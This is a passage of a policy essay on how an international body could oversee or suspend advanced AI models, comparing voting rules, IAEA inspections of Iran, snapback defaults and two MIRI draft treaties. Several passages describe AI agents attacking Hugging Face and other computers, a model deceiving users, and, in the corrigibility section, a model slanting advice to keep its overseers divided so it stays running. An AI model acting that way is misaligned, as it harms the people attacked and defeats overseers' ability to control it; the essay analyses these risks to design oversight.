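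A different objection is that China would have little power to block decisions even if it joined. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it, but he would encourage it to join later and excludes Taiwan from the founders to make that easier. If China bought every available share, it would have about 24% of the votes, well short of a blocking minority, and it would have no vote in the founders' test. Whenever the nine founders agreed, their 67% would be enough to pass a decision without China.

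The Soviet Union expected much the same treatment under the Baruch Plan. China might still join for the profits and access to the technology, but it would have to stop its most advanced training unless an American-led project approved. If it refused, the project would cut it off from trade in AI. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Without China, the project would also have no authority over the Chinese models its members might most want to stop.

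### Possible weights for an AI council

A broader council could base its votes on computing power, population or funding. The table below shows how much the choice would change countries' shares of the vote. The population shares are approximate, and the funding shares are those of the UN's regular budget. The computing power figures are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the United States has a large lead.

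| Votes based on | United States | China | India | Could block alone at two-thirds | Could block alone at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 60% | 20% | 2% | United States | United States, China |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | Nobody | China, India |
| Funding | 22% | 20% | 1% | Nobody | United States, China |
| Equal mix of all three | 29% | 19% | 7% | Nobody | United States, China |

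Weighting votes by computing power would favour the states that host the largest data centres. These states would have the most to lose from a suspension, so the extra votes might persuade them to join. They might also be more willing to declare their data centres to inspectors if doing so earned them votes. But the countries whose models most needed oversight would have the most power to prevent it, and each could gain votes by building more data centres. The founders would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counted for the United States or for the country where it was located. That technical definition could move votes from one government to another, as with Intelsat's long-distance calls.

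Weighting votes by population would favour India and China. On paper, it would give more weight to the people whom AI affects, but many of them have little influence over how their governments vote. If decisions needed two-thirds of the vote, India and China could block one together but not separately. The United States would have less power than under any of the other weights in the table, and would probably not join.

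Basing votes on funding would favour rich countries, but it would also help pay for the inspectors. If members could choose how much to pay, a rich host country could buy enough votes to protect its models. Fixed contributions would prevent this, but a large contributor could still threaten to stop paying.

If the three were combined, no country would have a veto over decisions that require a two-thirds majority. In the suspension case, an American host with 29% of the votes would need only about 5% more to block the order, which one or two allies might provide. A cap on each member's votes would reduce this advantage, as would a second route like Intelsat's.

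Any weights would also go out of date as AI spread. The IMF's members must vote to change their quotas, so a country with a veto can block a cut to its own share. Intelsat's permanent agreement instead tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and adjusted it regularly. An AI treaty could likewise recalculate votes each year by a fixed formula, without needing the consent of members who lost votes. But a great power that expected to fall behind might then refuse to sign.

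## Inspection without a veto: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The voting rules discussed so far apply to governments deciding whether to issue an order. Founders could instead move part of that decision out of any body where a great power can block it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly works this way. Its inspectors report on a country's nuclear activities, and a board in which nobody has a veto decides whether the country has broken its obligations. Vetoes apply only when the board passes its finding to the UN Security Council. The first premise of the argument for paralysis is that stopping an AI system needs a collective decision, and the IAEA's record helps test how much of that decision inspectors could take over.

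### From inspectors to the Security Council

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to military use. The agency has no general right to enter a country. Under Article III of its Statute, it applies safeguards (the inspections and accounting that track nuclear material) to projects it has assisted, or where states ask for them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) makes safeguards mandatory for most countries. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign a safeguards agreement that covers all its nuclear material.

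The state then declares its material and plants, and inspectors check the declaration through visits, measurements and samples. Article XII.C of the Statute sets out the procedure if they find a breach. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the procedure is automatic in theory. Inspectors "shall" report non-compliance to the Director General, who "shall" report it to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it "shall" tell the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

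Of the Board's 35 members, 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Under Article VI, each member has one vote. The budget needs two-thirds of those present and voting, but a simple majority decides most other questions, and abstentions don't count. If all 35 members voted yes or no, the Board's power to act by Coleman's measure would be 50%, compared with 2.6% for the Security Council.

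The Director General and his staff may not take instructions from any government, but he works under the Board's control. In practice, inspectors establish the facts, and the governments on the Board decide whether those facts amount to a breach. Neither the inspectors nor the Board can shut down a plant. The Board can ask a state to put things right and can suspend the IAEA's help, but for anything stronger it must refer its finding to the Security Council.

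### Iran's first referral

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran had been doing secret nuclear work. The IAEA investigated. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and, according to MyJoyOnline, referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. By the end of that year the Council had imposed sanctions and set up a committee to oversee them. China and Russia could each have vetoed the sanctions, so both must have been willing to let them pass.

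The finding came three years after the revelation, the referral five months after the finding, and the Council's sanctions less than a year after the referral. The stage without a veto was therefore the slowest. Inspectors needed time to investigate, and Britain, France and Germany spent much of the period negotiating with Iran in the hope of avoiding a referral.

The sanctions and further negotiations led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The inspectors' findings did not bind the United States, which withdrew in 2018 although IAEA reports had confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran continued to comply at first, but did so less as American sanctions tightened.

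### The second referral

The IAEA began a new investigation in 2018 into traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025, the Board found in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran's failure to explain undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. Burkina Faso, China and Russia voted against these findings, according to the defence news site SpaceWar.

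But the Board did not refer the case, and said it would decide the "timing and content" of its report to the Council later. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but gives no deadline. In the same resolution, the Board supported talks then under way between the United States and Iran, which may be why it waited.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare what remained of its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. According to Newsday, that resolution also did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after its finding (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral.

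| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | IAEA Board | Censure Iran for not cooperating | 20 | 2 | 12 | Passed |
| June 2025 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Passed |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Refer Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passed |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

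China and Russia voted against all four proposals, but they could block only the last. None of the Board's three resolutions would have passed if the Board had required 24 votes, two-thirds of all 35 members. If an AI agency required a supermajority of its whole board to declare a model dangerous, abstentions could block the declaration even if almost nobody voted against it.

The Security Council met the day after the referral. China's delegate voted against the agenda, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, but the meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Russia's ambassador said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The Council discussed the referral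 again in October, although Russia objected that the meeting was unlawful, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

As with North Korea, the voting rules had not changed, but China and Russia had become unwilling to punish the country. Because no state could veto the finding, the Board could reach a judgement both times, but the great powers still decided whether the Council would act on it.

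Both cases also moved slowly compared with AI development. The second investigation took about seven years to produce a finding, and a developer might release several generations of models in that time. In the suspension case, the inspectors' report and the board's vote on it would probably both need deadlines measured in days.

### What happens when inspectors lose access

Before the June 2025 attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. Iran then shut them out. Director General Rafael Grossi said in IAEA (2025) that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In the three months before mid-November 2026, Iran let inspectors visit only its Bushehr power plant, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

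As a result, the IAEA no longer knows where much of Iran's uranium is. Before the attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons need. Murphy reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA also cannot account for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

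A state that refuses entry to inspectors can in effect veto what they learn. The Board's 2025 resolution contains a partial remedy. Its second finding rested on the IAEA's inability to verify that Iran had not diverted any uranium, so the Board did not need proof of diversion. An AI treaty could copy this. If the host in the suspension case kept inspectors out of a data centre for more than a few days, the board could treat the refusal as grounds for a finding against it.

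Such a finding would put pressure on the host, but it would not recover the missing information. Grossi wrote in November that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the enriched uranium more than a year earlier. A gap would be even harder for an AI agency to recover from, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Inspectors who returned after a month might find the model switched off and have no way of knowing whether copies were running elsewhere.

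Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The findings didn't necessarily cause the attacks, and Israel had presumably planned its campaign well before the Board voted. But another country might still conclude from this sequence that inspections are dangerous.

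An American envoy, Jennifer Locetta, dismissed Iran's security argument and pointed out that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout the war. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Ukraine probably sees foreign inspectors at its power plants as some protection against attack, whereas Iran fears that they will help its enemies. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about inspection under the Baruch Plan.

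The host of an advanced AI model might share Iran's fear, because a rival that saw a report identifying the building where a dangerous model runs would know what to bomb or hack. The agency could keep such details confidential, as Grossi promised Iran after the US State Department offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work. But board members, several of whom might be the host's rivals, would need enough detail to judge the inspectors' case.

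### Penalties without the Security Council

An agency that could impose some penalties itself would not always need to refer a case to another body. The IAEA's Board can suspend assistance, and its General Conference can suspend a member's privileges by a two-thirds vote. Neither penalty matters to a country that has little use for the agency's help.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, has penalised a member in this way. It sends fact-finding missions to investigate alleged chemical attacks. Wasil and colleagues report that Syria lost some of its rights and privileges under the chemical weapons treaty after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. Russia repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, but no member has a veto in the OPCW.

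The penalty did little harm to Syria's leaders. But it was a judgement against Syria by an organisation with 193 member states, and Syria's allies could less easily dismiss that as an accusation by its enemies. Anyone who later tries to prosecute those responsible can also use the inspectors' evidence, if somebody has preserved it.

A public finding could have more effect on an AI company than it had on the Syrian government. If inspectors announced that a company's AI agents had broken into outside computers, hospitals and banks could stop using its models, insurers could raise its premiums, and victims could sue. None of this would need a vote in a council where the host had a veto. A treaty could therefore let inspectors publish which model caused an incident without asking governments to approve the conclusion first. The pressure would be much weaker if the model belonged to an army or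 a spy agency, which has no customers to lose.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; online July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would start by testing advanced models and later monitor compliance with shared rules and audit data centres. Much of its work would be checking that governments regulate their own developers properly. A separate agreement on advanced chips would allow only countries with a certified system of regulation to import them. A country that lost its certification would automatically lose access to those imports, without anyone having to bring the case before the Security Council.

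Belfield argues that inspectors could find the most advanced training because it needs enormous data centres, which only five to ten companies in the world can afford. Equipment supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear industry. Each of the nuclear goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But he accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if developers could train powerful models with much less computing power or across many smaller sites.

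*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists several common criticisms of nuclear comparisons: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the research, the technology is hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Belfield's argument about data centres partly answers the criticism about detection, at least for training, but is less useful for deciding what inspectors should conclude once they are inside.

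Laboratories can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and the IAEA has a standard figure for how much a weapon needs. Nobody has a comparable measure for a dangerous AI model. Belfield would select models for closer examination if their training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that several governments have used. The amount of computation is relatively easy to check, but a model above the threshold may be harmless and one below it may be dangerous. Inspectors would still have to test each model and interpret the results. The host's experts could dispute that interpretation more easily than a measurement of uranium, so the board would probably have more to argue about than the IAEA's does.

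In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, made the more modest proposal that the UN set up a small unit to evaluate models, using staff and equipment it already has. The UN would invite developers to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and American governments to this unit. Accascina asks why two countries should have this assurance about safety while the other 191 do not. The unit would have no power to stop a model, but its reports could give governments without their own testers an independent source of evidence.

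The tools for deeper inspection are still in development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the US government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Martin and Kelly, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI.

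### When the great powers are the ones under inspection

The main objection to these proposals is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries weaker than the ones that run it. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. The treaty does not require them to accept inspections, though all five have offered some of their civilian plants for inspection. The leading AI developers are in two of these states, the United States and China. An AI treaty that followed the nuclear model exactly would exempt the countries that most needed inspecting, but they might refuse to join a treaty without that exemption.

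Accascina replies that American and Soviet control of nuclear technology also seemed to rule out an agreement in 1953. Four years later the IAEA was in operation, because both governments had decided they would rather be able to see what was happening. The speed is encouraging, but neither government opened its weapons programme to the agency. The Statute let them support an agency that would inspect other countries' reactors. The precedent therefore works better for a body that oversees smaller AI powers than for one that could inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek.

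The START treaties are a better precedent because the two superpowers agreed to inspect each other. Under the first treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian officials could visit suspicious sites at short notice. Each country also kept inspectors around the clock at certain facilities in the other, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Great powers will therefore sometimes accept inspection, even of their most sensitive military programmes.

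But they kept control of the consequences, because a joint commission settled disputes by consensus and each side therefore had a veto. The inspections also depended on the wider relationship between the two governments. Russia halted them in August 2022. The following February it suspended its participation in the latest treaty, New START, giving Western support for Ukraine as its main reason. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but each lost an important way of checking that the other did.

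The chemical weapons treaty goes further because the OPCW can send inspectors to any member state, including China, Russia and the United States. Its members accepted inspection along with a ban on the weapons for everyone. Governments are unlikely to accept a comparable ban on advanced AI because they expect it to make them richer as well as stronger. The biological weapons treaty may be a closer parallel to AI in this respect. It has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' secrets. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and the programme stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

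Some of the concern about secrets may have a technical solution. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. The method could help detect a hidden training run in a rival's data centre. It would not establish whether a declared model was safe, because testers need access to the model itself to judge that.

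Access to chips could give some countries a reason to accept inspection, but the threat of losing it would mean little to the United States, which controls much of the supply with its allies. China might see the arrangement as in effect an American export control and respond by making more of its own chips. Developers' voluntary agreements avoid this problem, but a company or its government can end them when the results become inconvenient.

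Reciprocity seems the most promising of these answers. The United States would let inspectors into its data centres to learn what was happening in China's, and China would do the same. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that even the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face could help them reach that understanding, since agents that escape from an American developer can attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones.

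## What happens when the body cannot decide

The argument that deadlock would paralyze the body depends on the premise that an AI keeps running unless the body orders it to stop. This is true only if the treaty makes continued operation the default.

### Vetoes over prohibition and permission

A host's veto can keep a model running when the council has to vote to prohibit it. If the model needs the council's permission to run, a rival's veto can stop it, and the host's own veto cannot help because it can only block approval.

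A council with the Security Council's voting rule would vote to suspend a model in only 2.6% of the possible voting patterns. If the model's permission expired unless the council voted to renew it, the model would have to stop in 97.4% of them.

In the same way, Russia's 2024 veto could end the expert panel on North Korea, which needed renewal, but not the sanctions.

The default determines whether members' disagreements leave dangerous models running or safe ones switched off, but changing it does not make members better at judging whether a model is dangerous.

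### Sanctions that returned by default

In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and provided for the end of UN sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the resolution also set out a "snapback" process for reinstating the sanctions automatically if Iran broke the deal. Any government taking part in the deal could start this process by notifying the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council acted within 30 days to keep them lifted.

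France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that South Korea tabled the draft as that month's Council president and then abstained. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana also abstained. A week later China and Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months. *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (United Nations, 2025) reports that every member voted the same way again.

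Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine required, so they failed without a veto. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed either draft even if it had won nine votes. If the Council had voted on an ordinary resolution to impose the same sanctions, the nine states that opposed relief could have supplied the votes required, but China or Russia could have vetoed it. The 2015 resolution instead required a vote to continue sanctions relief, so China and Russia could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

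The default also changed the bargaining. Britain and France offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. They could wait because the sanctions would come back if the talks failed. In an ordinary dispute over new sanctions, delay would have helped Iran.

Iran and its supporters did not accept the outcome. Russia's representative said there were no legal or procedural grounds for snapback and that the three European governments were themselves "chronic violators" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China pointed to disagreements within the Council over whether the process had been validly started. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.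 Iran's ambassador said his country recognised no obligation to implement the decision, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*.

Resolution 2231 also had an expiry date, 18 October 2025. Russia argued that the resolution would end that day because the Council had not extended it. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its representative said. The Western governments held that the old sanctions would already have returned on the evening of 27 September. The resolution therefore contained two defaults with opposite effects, and each side relied on the one that supported its position.

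Most Council members considered the sanctions legally back in force, but a year later the committee and expert panel meant to monitor them were still not operating. Snapback had removed the need for a vote on the sanctions, but later steps still needed agreement. An AI treaty that suspended models automatically could fail in the same way if the council then had to agree on who would check that the models were off.

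China and Russia accepted snapback in 2015 as part of a deal that ended sanctions on a partner. A host would give up more by accepting a similar rule for its own best model, and it might agree only if the rule applied equally to its rivals' models.

### Inspection requests and trade rulings

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects a violation. The inspection goes ahead by default. To stop it, three-quarters of the executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, must vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting state and the state facing inspection cannot take part in that vote.

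The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, instead requires 30 of its council's 51 members to vote for an inspection, so 22 members could prevent one by abstaining. If each council divided evenly, the chemical weapons inspection would proceed but the nuclear test inspection would not.

The test-ban treaty reverses the default once inspectors are at work. After their first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. An inspection is therefore hard to start but also fairly hard to stop. An AI treaty could do the opposite and let a suspension start easily and end unless the council extends it.

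These rules are largely untested. No government requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a sensitive site to inspectors because too few council members had objected.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used its default far more often. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The WTO's founders replaced this rule with reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The government that won the case has no reason to reject it, so adoption became almost automatic.

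But the founders left appointments to the WTO's appeals body under ordinary consensus. The body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. The United States, which complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, refused to agree to new appointments, and by December 2019 fewer than three members remained. A government that lost at the first stage could then keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

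Reverse consensus would transfer much of an AI council's power to its inspectors. If a suspension they recommended took effect unless all fifteen members rejected it, a single rival of the host could keep it in force. The host could no longer block the suspension itself, so it would have more reason to block the appointment of inspectors. To prevent this, the treaty could let inspectors stay in office until their successors arrived, or let a majority choose them.

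### Two draft treaties

Two draft treaties from the autumn of 2025 would both restrict the training of powerful models and monitor the chips used for it. Both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The drafts differ most in who can block a decision.

The September draft has an executive council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. Each state has one vote and none has a veto. The council tries for up to 24 hours to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it fails, it decides by a majority of those present and voting.

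A host could still obstruct this council by organising a boycott. Ten members must be present for a meeting to count, so six could block a meeting by staying away. The five permanent members would need at least one elected member to join their boycott.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the November draft of the treaty with a commentary. The draft starts with a council of only the United States and China. They can add other states later, but every decision to act needs consensus. Either country can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, whose staff track chips, check how people use them and monitor training.

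| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China at first |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority, after up to 24 hours of seeking consensus | Consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Majority | Consensus |
| Emergency changes by the Director-General | Last 30 days, then need a majority | Last 30 days, then need consensus |
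| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds | Consensus |

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI lies, that no agreement would work without both countries, and that rules are quicker to change with fewer governments to satisfy. Their argument is plausible while the two countries agree. The November draft gives each of them the veto that great powers supposedly demand, so either could block a decision when they disagree. The September draft would let other states outvote them both, which makes deadlock less likely, but the two countries might refuse to join that council.

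The rule on challenge inspections shows how much the default matters. The November draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but requires the council's consensus to start an inspection. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection. It could also reject individual inspectors, since the requesting state and the inspected state must both approve the team. A blocked inspection would not leave the other side completely uninformed, because both governments would still have their own intelligence agencies and would receive everything the technical body learned.

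### Three deadlocks under the November draft

The November draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than developers used for some leading models of 2025. Runs below 10²² calculations need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would reach this lower limit in about a week. If the United States and China deadlocked, the effect on a run between the two limits would depend on when the deadlock occurred.

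Before such a run can begin, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve it in writing. This gives each country a veto over permission, so either could block the other's new models by doing nothing. The rule contradicts the premise that AI development continues when the overseers disagree.

Suppose both inspectors approve a run in China, and a week later tests show that the model is learning to attack computer networks. The technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe, but China can veto the order and continue the run. The United States could have prevented the run by withholding its inspector's signature, but the inspector's objection alone can't stop the run once it has begun.

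The treaty could remove this difference by making approval temporary. If both inspectors had to sign again every week, either could end a run by declining. This would also give each government many more chances to interfere with its rival's work.

The third deadlock concerns emergency changes to the rules. The Director-General, who leads the technical body, can immediately tighten the limits on training, unmonitored chips or research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. After another such discovery, the Director-General could lower the upper limit from 10²⁴ calculations to about 1.4 × 10²³ to compensate. If either country withheld approval, the old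 limit would return on day 31, and developers could lawfully train models that would previously have needed 7.2 times as much computation.

Ordinary progress could weaken the limits more slowly. The same research suggests that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If this continued and the council could not agree to change a limit, after two years the same limit would permit abilities that had once needed nine times as much computation. The draft bans much of the research behind these gains but says that some progress may continue anyway.

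One argument for requiring consensus is that it makes it hard for governments to loosen the rules under short-term pressure. If a treaty begins with a strict ban, deadlock keeps the ban in place. This works as long as the original limits remain adequate, but the council may need to tighten them when its members trust each other least.

The draft does less for the suspension case, where people already use the model. It concentrates on training, on the grounds that controls on running models would have to be more intrusive. The treaty would let owners keep using many existing models under supervision. It allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, but the council would need consensus to use them, so the host could refuse.

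Under the November draft, a deadlock might not preserve the status quo for long. Any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards, but a council member that had carried out a strike could block any finding against itself. The possibility of attack might persuade a host to accept a pause. An attack might also start a war between nuclear powers, which would be worse than many of the deadlocks it could resolve.

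### What a corrigible AI should do

The usual definitions of a corrigible AI do not settle what it should do when its overseer is a council that cannot agree. The AI's builders have to decide in advance how it should treat the absence of a decision.

They would probably want a simple test that the model could apply without interpreting the council's diplomacy. For example, the council could send each renewal in a form that nobody could forge, and the model could check whether a valid one had arrived by the deadline. Otherwise the model might have to judge whether the council was deadlocked or just slow, or whether a delegate's angry message counted as an order.

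If builders tell the model to continue, hospitals, banks and other users keep their service, and no state can cut off that service just by withholding its vote. But the model also keeps running if the inspectors are right about the danger, and the host can protect the model by prolonging the dispute.

Suspending the model during the dispute reduces the harm it does, but everyone who depends on it loses access, whether or not the inspectors' concerns are sound. Anthropic's customers similarly lost access after the US directive of June 2026.

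One compromise is to keep only essential services running. A hospital might keep using the model to read scans while the company stopped running its coding agents, which could break into other computers. But governments would have to agree on the list of essential services before a dispute began. The host would have an incentive to call almost everything essential, and its rivals would want a short list.

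This compromise also works better for some dangers than for others. Cutting agents' connection to the internet may be enough if that access is the problem, but letting a model advise doctors is still risky if it is deliberately deceiving people. An older model that inspectors had already examined could take over the essential work if the company kept it available and hospitals practised switching to it.

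Whether a model continues or stops by default when the council cannot decide, a capable model has a possible reason to interfere. A model that benefits from staying on gains from prolonged disagreement if the default is to continue, and from winning a renewal if the default is to stop. Carey and Everitt's condition that a corrigible AI must not improperly influence human decisions rules out both kinds of interference. If the council needed unanimity, a model would probably find it easier to keep the council divided than to win its approval, since slanted advice to one delegate could be enough. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a suspect model continue by default.

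The default could also depend on the evidence. A model might keep running during an ordinary disagreement but be limited to essential services if inspectors reported a specific danger. A rival could not trigger the restriction just by voting no, and the host could not veto it. This would give the inspectors considerable power, so governments would fight harder over who appointed them.

### Blackmail and renewal deadlines

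When a permission expires, any state that can veto its renewal can demand something in return for its vote, even something unrelated to AI. A government might agree to renew a rival's model only if the rival lifted tariffs or stopped selling weapons to a neighbour. Buchanan and Tullock predicted this kind of bargaining in their analysis of unanimity. It would be especially severe here because the economy of the country hosting the model might suffer more with every day of delay.

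Frequent renewals make the problem worse. Suppose five states hold vetoes, and each has a 5% chance of refusing any given renewal, independently of the others. All five agree to a single renewal about 77% of the time. The chance of getting through a year without a refusal falls to about 36% with four renewals a year, and to less than 5% with monthly renewals. Real governments might refuse less often because they would fear retaliation, but they might also refuse several times in a row during a crisis.

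The same risk applies to a licensing scheme that Scher and colleagues mention as a possible addition to their draft. New AI chips would have locks that needed regular approval from several countries. If one country left the treaty, the others could disable its chips by withholding approval. This would make it hard for a country to leave and develop superintelligence alone, but would also let the others threaten a member that had broken no rule.

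Supporters of a veto over permission can try to limit its use. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities and other institutions the power to halt military uses of AI research. It would restrict this power to dangers defined in advance, require a collective decision and allow appeals. A treaty could likewise require a state that refused to renew permission to cite a specific finding by inspectors, and let a court overturn refusals that had no such basis. Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile groups might still capture the institutions that hold the veto.

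Another safeguard is to make the automatic stop short. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off a widely used model costs $1 billion a day and that an attack by the model would cost $100 billion. Looking only at these costs, a one-day stop that prevents the attack is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is greater than 1%, and a thirty-day stop only if it is greater than 30%. The daily cost could also rise as hospitals and banks used up their backups. Inspectors might therefore need less evidence to start a suspension than the council should need to continue it.

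Under one possible rule, a finding by inspectors would suspend a model for seven days, after which it would restart unless nine of the fifteen council members voted to extend the suspension. Neither the country hosting the model nor a rival would have a veto, because the host could not prevent the first week's suspension and the rival could not prolong it alone. A great power might accept this rule more readily than one that could keep its model off indefinitely.

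If the council failed to find nine votes, though, a dangerous model would come back after a week. The founders could instead keep it off until nine members voted to restart it, but a few hostile states could impose a long suspension on a safe model. They might reasonably require a restart vote for a model that could cause deaths on a vast scale, but an automatic restart would probably be better for one that had leaked some customer records.

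### Deadlines and the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The table below compares these dates with the deadlines in existing treaties and the two MIRI drafts. The first column of dates assumes that somebody raised the alarm at the start of 11 July, and the second assumes that nobody did until the start of 20 July.

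| Deadline | Time allowed | Alarm on 11 July | Alarm on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours | 11 July | 20 July |
| Seeking consensus before a vote (September draft) | 24 hours | 12 July | 21 July |
| Deciding on a test-ban inspection | 96 hours | 15 July | 24 July |
| Answering another member's concern (November draft) | 5 days | 16 July | 25 July |
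| Voting to continue sanctions relief for Iran | 30 days | 10 August | 19 August |

If the council had known at once which company's agents were responsible, only the first two deadlines would have expired before the attack ended. Under the September draft's 24-hour limit, the council could have voted on 12 July, in time to prevent part of the attack. The November draft gives a government five days to answer another member's concern. Scher and colleagues deliberately made this period shorter than the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they suggest that even five days may be too long, as it would have been here.

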